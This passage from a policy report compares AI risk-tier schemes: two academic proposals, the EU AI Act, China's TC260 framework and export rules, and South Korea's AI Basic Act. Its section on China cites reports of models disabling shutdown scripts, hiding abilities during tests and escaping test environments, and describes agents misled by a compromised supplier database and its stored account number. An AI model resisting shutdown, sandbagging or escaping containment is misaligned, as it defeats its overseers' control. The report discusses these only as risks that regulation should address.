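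There is a case for putting the invoice agent in Tier 3. Toh and Jain argue that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any misuse or malfunction. Full records would help the manufacturer trace a bad payment, and a supplier with the power to revoke access could stop an agent that had gone wrong. A regulator that doesn't yet know how a new kind of agent fails may also prefer to start with strict rules.

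But most of Tier 3's requirements are about who may have the system. The manufacturer is a legitimate business, so it would pass the vetting and then face the same risk of paying a fraudulent invoice. A daily limit at the bank would cap the loss, but Tier 3 doesn't require one.

The ban on downloadable weights also causes a problem because the tutor and the agent use the same model file, which is allowed to be open for the tutor but not for the agent. Anyone could download it for schoolwork and connect it to a bank account. Toh and Jain use "AI system" for both models and the agents built on them, so their scheme doesn't settle the first element of a tier system, which is the thing it classifies. Restricting the whole agent does little while its parts are public, but restricting the weights means the school loses an open model because of what a manufacturer did with it.

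The rule also sends most combinations of scores to the top tier. Four axes with three possible tiers each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Only one has a 1 on every axis, 15 have a highest score of 2, and the remaining 65, or 80 percent, go to Tier 3. Real products aren't spread evenly over the combinations, since many would score low on everything. Still, adding an axis can only raise a product's tier. Toh and Jain themselves warn against using worries about frontier systems to lock down systems that pose little risk.

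Their paper also contains a formula that could treat the agent more leniently. It would allow the widest access at which expected risk stays within a limit:

**R(C, A, D, K) ≤ R_max**

Here R is the expected risk, C is capability, A is autonomy, D is the consequence of the domain and K is the strength of the controls that come with access, such as identity checks and the power to revoke it. A high A raises the risk, but a low C and D can keep R small. A regulator that used this formula could give wide access to an agent with a tiny budget, while the highest-axis rule would put that agent in Tier 3 whatever its budget.

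#### Attaching duties to each axis

A law could instead attach duties to each axis separately. The invoice agent's capability would trigger no duties, but its autonomy would require a spending limit, a clerk's approval for new payees and a log that the agent can't edit. A model with strong hacking skills and no tools would need dangerous-capability tests and protection for its weights, but no spending limit. The tutor would need none of these.

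Separate duties can miss dangerous combinations, such as when someone delegates authority to a model that can hack past its limits. A law can add a duty for that combination, which is more precise than treating all autonomous software as frontier AI, but lawmakers have to think of the combination first.

A single tier still has practical advantages. A school can understand "Tier 1" without hiring a lawyer, and an inspector has only one label to check. A regulator could keep the label for information and base the duties on the individual axes.

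Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to oversee the tiers, using criteria from an international standards organisation. They accept that weights leak and that some developers will publish them regardless of the rules. The scheme would slow the spread of frontier models and make it more expensive, but wouldn't stop it.

### Tiers based on expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends sorting AI systems by expected harm and fixing the response to each tier in advance. That keeps a company from waiting until it has an expensive model ready for sale to decide how much risk is too much. The memo covers only advanced AI and draws on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

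Expected harm depends on likelihood and severity. Suppose the invoice agent has a 2 percent chance each year of malfunctioning for a whole working day. By the earlier calculation, it could lose $96,000 in that time:

0.02 × $96,000 = $1,920 a year

With a daily limit of $1,000 at the bank, the figure falls to $20. By this measure, the agent ranks near the bottom of any scale that also includes models capable of helping with biological weapons, and the bank limit counts in the manufacturer's favor.

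Multiplying likelihood by severity can make a rare catastrophe look like a moderate risk, so the memo also discusses a grid that rates the two separately. In its example, regulators might accept an 85 percent chance of minor harm or a 1 percent chance of serious harm, but reject a 95 percent chance of minor harm or a 5 percent chance of serious harm.

Some harms are hard to quantify in this way. Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks suit the method fairly well, because organisations already report incidents and small attacks are likely to come before large ones. But loss of control has too wide a range of outcomes, and damage to fundamental rights may not be quantifiable at all. For harms that can't be quantified, Caputo and colleagues would describe representative scenarios and base the tiers on how much of a scenario has come true. They would rely on capability tests alone only as a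 last resort, although most companies currently do so.

They also recommend safety buffers because estimates are uncertain. For example, a developer might estimate its model's expected harm at $400,000 a year when a higher tier begins at $1 million. If the true figure could be three times as high, or $1.2 million, the model should go into the higher tier. Buffers should be larger in the upper tiers, where a mistake would do more harm.

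A system's tier should be open to change. The memo calls for a forecast before training begins, tests at several points during training, and new assessments after fine-tuning and after release. The forecast matters because some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, have to be in place from the start. A released model may move to a higher tier because someone finds a way around its safeguards or connects it to better tools. If the model's weights are open, reclassifying it at that point is too late to affect existing copies.

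Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to choose precautions. A regulator could let companies pick any combination that reduces risk enough, which rewards cheaper safety methods. It could also prescribe particular measures regardless of cost, which makes more sense when nobody can measure their effects well or the regulator doesn't trust the companies' estimates. A regulator can combine the two, for example by requiring companies to secure model weights but letting them choose their other safeguards.

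The memo's firmest claim is that governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk society takes on. Companies know the technology best, but they also have competitive reasons to cut corners. Caputo and colleagues admit that it's still unclear how a government would find out what the public will accept.

### The EU's two classifications

The EU's AI Act classifies uses of AI separately from general-purpose models. One product can fall under both classifications, and different companies may have the duties.

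| What the Act sorts | Class | Example | Main duties | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Prohibited | Detecting employees' emotions from their voices | Nobody may sell or use it for this | February 2025 |
| Uses | High-risk | Ranking job applicants | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Uses | Transparency duties only | A customer-service chatbot | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
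| Uses | Minimal risk | A spam filter | No further duties | Not applicable |
| Models | General-purpose | A mid-sized language model | Documentation and a copyright policy | August 2025 |
| Models | General-purpose with systemic risk | A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Also evaluations, incident reports and security | August 2025 |

The use classes are only loosely ranked, since transparency duties can also apply to high-risk systems. For example, an interview chatbot that scores applicants has to meet both the transparency and the high-risk requirements.

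A product can rank high on one classification and low on the other. A spelling tool built on a frontier model has a minimal-risk use, so the company that sells it has few duties, while the model's developer has the heaviest model duties. A small model that only ranks CVs is not general-purpose, but its use is high-risk. A highest-axis rule would give both products the same top label, and no one could tell from the label which company had which duties.

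The Act also ranks the tutor and the invoice agent in the opposite order from Toh and Jain's model. Annex III lists systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes in schools, including when the results steer a pupil's learning. The maths tutor marks answers and chooses exercises, so it would probably be high-risk. Paying invoices is not on the list, so using the agent for that is probably minimal-risk.

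| Product | Toh and Jain's model | EU use class |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tutor | Tier 1 | Probably high-risk |
| Software that ranks job applicants but takes no action | Probably Tier 2 | High-risk |
| Invoice agent | Tier 3 | Probably minimal risk |

Toh and Jain worry mainly about powerful systems controlled by unaccountable actors, while the EU's list is meant to protect people's rights and opportunities. A wrong mark can affect a child's education even if the model could never help anyone build a weapon. The hiring tool ranks so low under Toh and Jain's proposal because their examples of high-consequence domains don't include employment. How much money an agent can spend has little bearing on whether it falls under the EU's list.

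#### Why the EU added a classification of models

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by intended use. This suited software with a clear purpose, such as scoring exams, but not the model behind ChatGPT, which could draft poems, write code or assess job applicants. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the proposal was published.

A purely use-based law would have left most of the compliance work to OpenAI's customers. A company that built a hiring tool on the model would have had to account for the tool's accuracy and bias without access to the model's training data or the ability to retrain it. The law also would not have addressed dangers that no customer intended, such as the model helping someone carry out a cyberattack.

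In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for governing these models only through codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers. That December, negotiators agreed on two levels of binding duties, the higher one for models with systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. The cut-off for systemic risk is 10²⁵ FLOP.

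The Act's duties for models depend on a provider placing the model on the EU market. A laboratory that uses a new model only for its own research may have no duties under the Act, even though the model can be stolen or escape at that stage. Once the laboratory decides to sell the model, it must address risks from the model's whole life, including its training.

#### The Code of Practice

The Act describes model providers' duties broadly, and the voluntary Code of Practice turns them into concrete steps. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains how the draft followed the two levels. The draft's copyright section covered all general-purpose models, its transparency section covered all except exempt open models, and its safety and security section covered only models with systemic risk. The final version, published in July 2025, kept this division.

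The code adds further tiers within the top class of models. Signatories define these tiers for each systemic risk, mostly by what a model can do, and decide which are acceptable. A company might set one tier at helping a novice exploit a known software flaw and a higher one at finding and exploiting new flaws without help.

The EU therefore fixes the compute cut-off in law but leaves much of the decision about acceptable risk to developers. The Commission's AI Office can challenge a weak choice and, since August 2026, fine providers. This is more supervision than SB 53 provides, but it falls short of what Caputo and colleagues recommend because the company makes the first proposal and knows far more about the model than the official reviewing the proposal.

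#### The 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

The Commission had a practical reason to ask for more time. The technical standards that explain how to meet the duties were late, and a company can't easily prove that its hiring software is accurate enough before anyone has agreed how to measure accuracy. But schools and employers are using high-risk systems in the meantime. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the deadline, unless their design later changes significantly, so a later deadline also lets more systems avoid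 the duties for years.

The amendment did not change the Act's basic structure. The model rules, which lawmakers added last, are already in force, but the high-risk duties at the centre of the original proposal are not. The developer of a frontier model must assess its systemic risks now. The company that sells the maths tutor has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk duties, though it must still follow data protection law.

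### China's separate rules and its framework

China has no single AI law like the EU's. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has issued binding rules for one technology or service after another:

- Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022. They also require platforms that assign work, such as food-delivery apps, to protect workers' pay and rest.
- Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated voices, faces and other media, followed in January 2023.
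- Rules on generative AI services have applied since August 2023. Public services that can influence opinion have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.
- Labelling rules for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025.

This method lets the CAC respond quickly to a new product, but one product can fall under several sets of rules at once. A video app that recommends clips and generates voices is subject to all four. The generative AI rules apply to services offered to the public in China. They exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so an unreleased frontier model and a company's internal appraisal tool can both fall outside them.

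Enforcement has increased. Mills reports that in 2026 the CAC acted against apps including ByteDance's video editor Jianying and its image generator Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules.

#### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) comes closer to a general tier system. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, prepared the framework under the CAC's guidance. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the release date as 14 September. Version 2.0 introduced principles for grading risk a year earlier, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

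The framework sorts risks by where they come from. Some are inherent in the technology, such as biased training data. Others arise when people apply it, and the rest are wider effects on society, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. The framework then calls for grading the risks by the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use, and for matching precautions to the grade.

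The Chinese approach usefully takes scale into account, so wide use of a tool could itself justify a higher grade. The EU's high-risk class treats a CV-ranking tool the same way whether one employer uses it or a thousand do, so it does not address the problem of many employers rejecting the same applicant. To grade by scale, a regulator would need to know how many organisations had bought the tool, which sellers may be reluctant to reveal.

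The treatment of agents is much more detailed than in the EU's Act. TC260 lists four groups of risks, and the invoice agent could suffer from all of them:

- Identity and permissions: the agent inherits a clerk's account and uses it for payments that the clerk never meant to allow.
- Reasoning and planning: it misunderstands an instruction to clear the backlog and pays disputed bills.
- Tool use: a compromised supplier database gives it a criminal's account number.
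- Memory: it stores that number and keeps using it after the supplier has repaired the database.

The risk from memory is easy to miss. An agent can carry false information into later tasks even after someone removes the malicious message or fixes the tool. The framework also has a separate nine-page appendix on managing agents' risks.

The document takes loss of control seriously, although some Chinese experts consider such scenarios exaggerated. Its preface warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can predict or control. A boxed section cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests and broke out of test environments into real systems. These dangers fall under frontier development because they can arise before a model has any customers.

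The framework describes different weaknesses in closed and open models. Outsiders can't easily audit a closed model's safeguards, and users can't adjust them. With an open model, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't control the copies. The comparison leaves out the benefits of each, but it is helpful because it does not treat secrecy as proof of safety. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), which reproduces a television interview about the framework, the interviewer says the framework also sets red lines for people who download and use open models.

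"Red lines" may be too strong a term for a voluntary document. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but gives regulators a benchmark. Ignoring it breaks no law, but a company that does so may struggle to defend itself if an official later asks what precautions it took.

The checks the framework relies on are also incomplete. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state-media report, describes a plan to combine companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. A company running a downloaded model would want it tested for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of its safeguards. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, acknowledges that China still lacks regular professional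 testing for all three.

#### A numerical tier for exports

China's proposed export controls from October include a firmer cut-off. They would restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters, according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) from the business news site Caixin (财新网). Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion, is above the cut-off, and Kimi K2, with about one trillion, is below it.

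Officials can check a parameter count more easily than a developer's account of its training compute, but the count is a cruder measure of capability. K2 would rank above the dense model from the earlier compute calculation under the export rule, but it ranks below it under the EU's threshold.

China's proposal also sorts technologies by what they do. According to Xinhua, it would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would require a licence for technology that helps find software flaws. The distinction is sensible, since defenders also need to find flaws. But the controls are lenient towards open releases, so they would do little to keep dangerous open models from spreading.

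### South Korea's hybrid

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines several classifications in one law. "High-impact" AI covers listed uses such as healthcare, energy, hiring and loan decisions, and its providers must manage risks, protect users and arrange human oversight. Providers of generative AI must tell users that they are using it and label its output. Further safety duties apply to the most powerful systems, for which the government set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's.

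The Act also requires large foreign AI companies without a Korean office to appoint a local representative. That would help in a case like DeepSeek's, where the regulator needs somebody to answer its questions, but it wouldn't change where the app sends users' data.

Fines for breaking the main duties reach only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing them. For a global company, the need to keep selling in South Korea is probably a stronger reason to comply than the fines.

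### How the systems cover the five categories

The table compares the two proposals and the three legal systems. "Gap" marks a harm that the tiers do not cover, even if another law does.

| Category | Toh and Jain | Caputo and colleagues | EU | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier development | A ceiling on capability. Gap: few duties during training | Tiers from before training until after release | Systemic-risk duties. Gap: models that never reach the market | Guidance on loss of control. Gap: generative AI rules miss unreleased models | Safety duties above 10²⁶ operations |
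| Autonomous agents | High autonomy leads to Tier 3. Gap: no spending or permission limits | New tests when tools add capability. Gap: modest agents | Duties depend on the use and the model. Gap: agents with unlisted uses | Detailed guidance. Gap: little of it binds companies | Gap: no separate duties for agents |
| Foreign-hosted apps | Gap: no axis for the host's location | Gap: location plays no part | Gap: location doesn't affect the class; the GDPR covers transfers | Gap: location is not a grading factor; data laws apply | A local representative for large foreign companies. Gap: location doesn't affect the class |
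| Open-weight models | Open in Tier 1, barred in Tier 3. Gap: existing copies | A higher tier if attackers can remove safeguards | Lighter duties below systemic risk. Gap: cheap removal of safeguards | Guidance on use. Gap: no recall of copies | Gap: no separate class |
| Workplace tools | Declared use counts. Gap: hiring is not a listed domain | Scenarios for harm to rights. Gap: simple software | High-risk duties. Gap: most start in December 2027 | Duties for platforms that assign work. Gap: many internal tools | High-impact duties for hiring |

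The gaps on foreign hosting are the least worrying. Data protection law already covers where data goes for all software. Making AI tiers depend on the host's country would also produce odd results, because a spelling tool could rise to the same tier as a weapons-capable model by moving to a data centre in another country.

Agents are a bigger problem, because other laws mostly determine who pays after a loss and don't require a spending limit beforehand. Toh and Jain's model would restrict who could obtain the manufacturer's invoice agent, but not how much the agent could spend. In the EU and South Korea, the firm could probably let the agent pay unlimited sums without breaking any AI-specific duty. China's guidance comes closest to addressing this risk, since it would keep the agent within the authority its user gave it. But if the user had authorised unlimited payments, a bank or a cautious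 accountant would have to set the limit.
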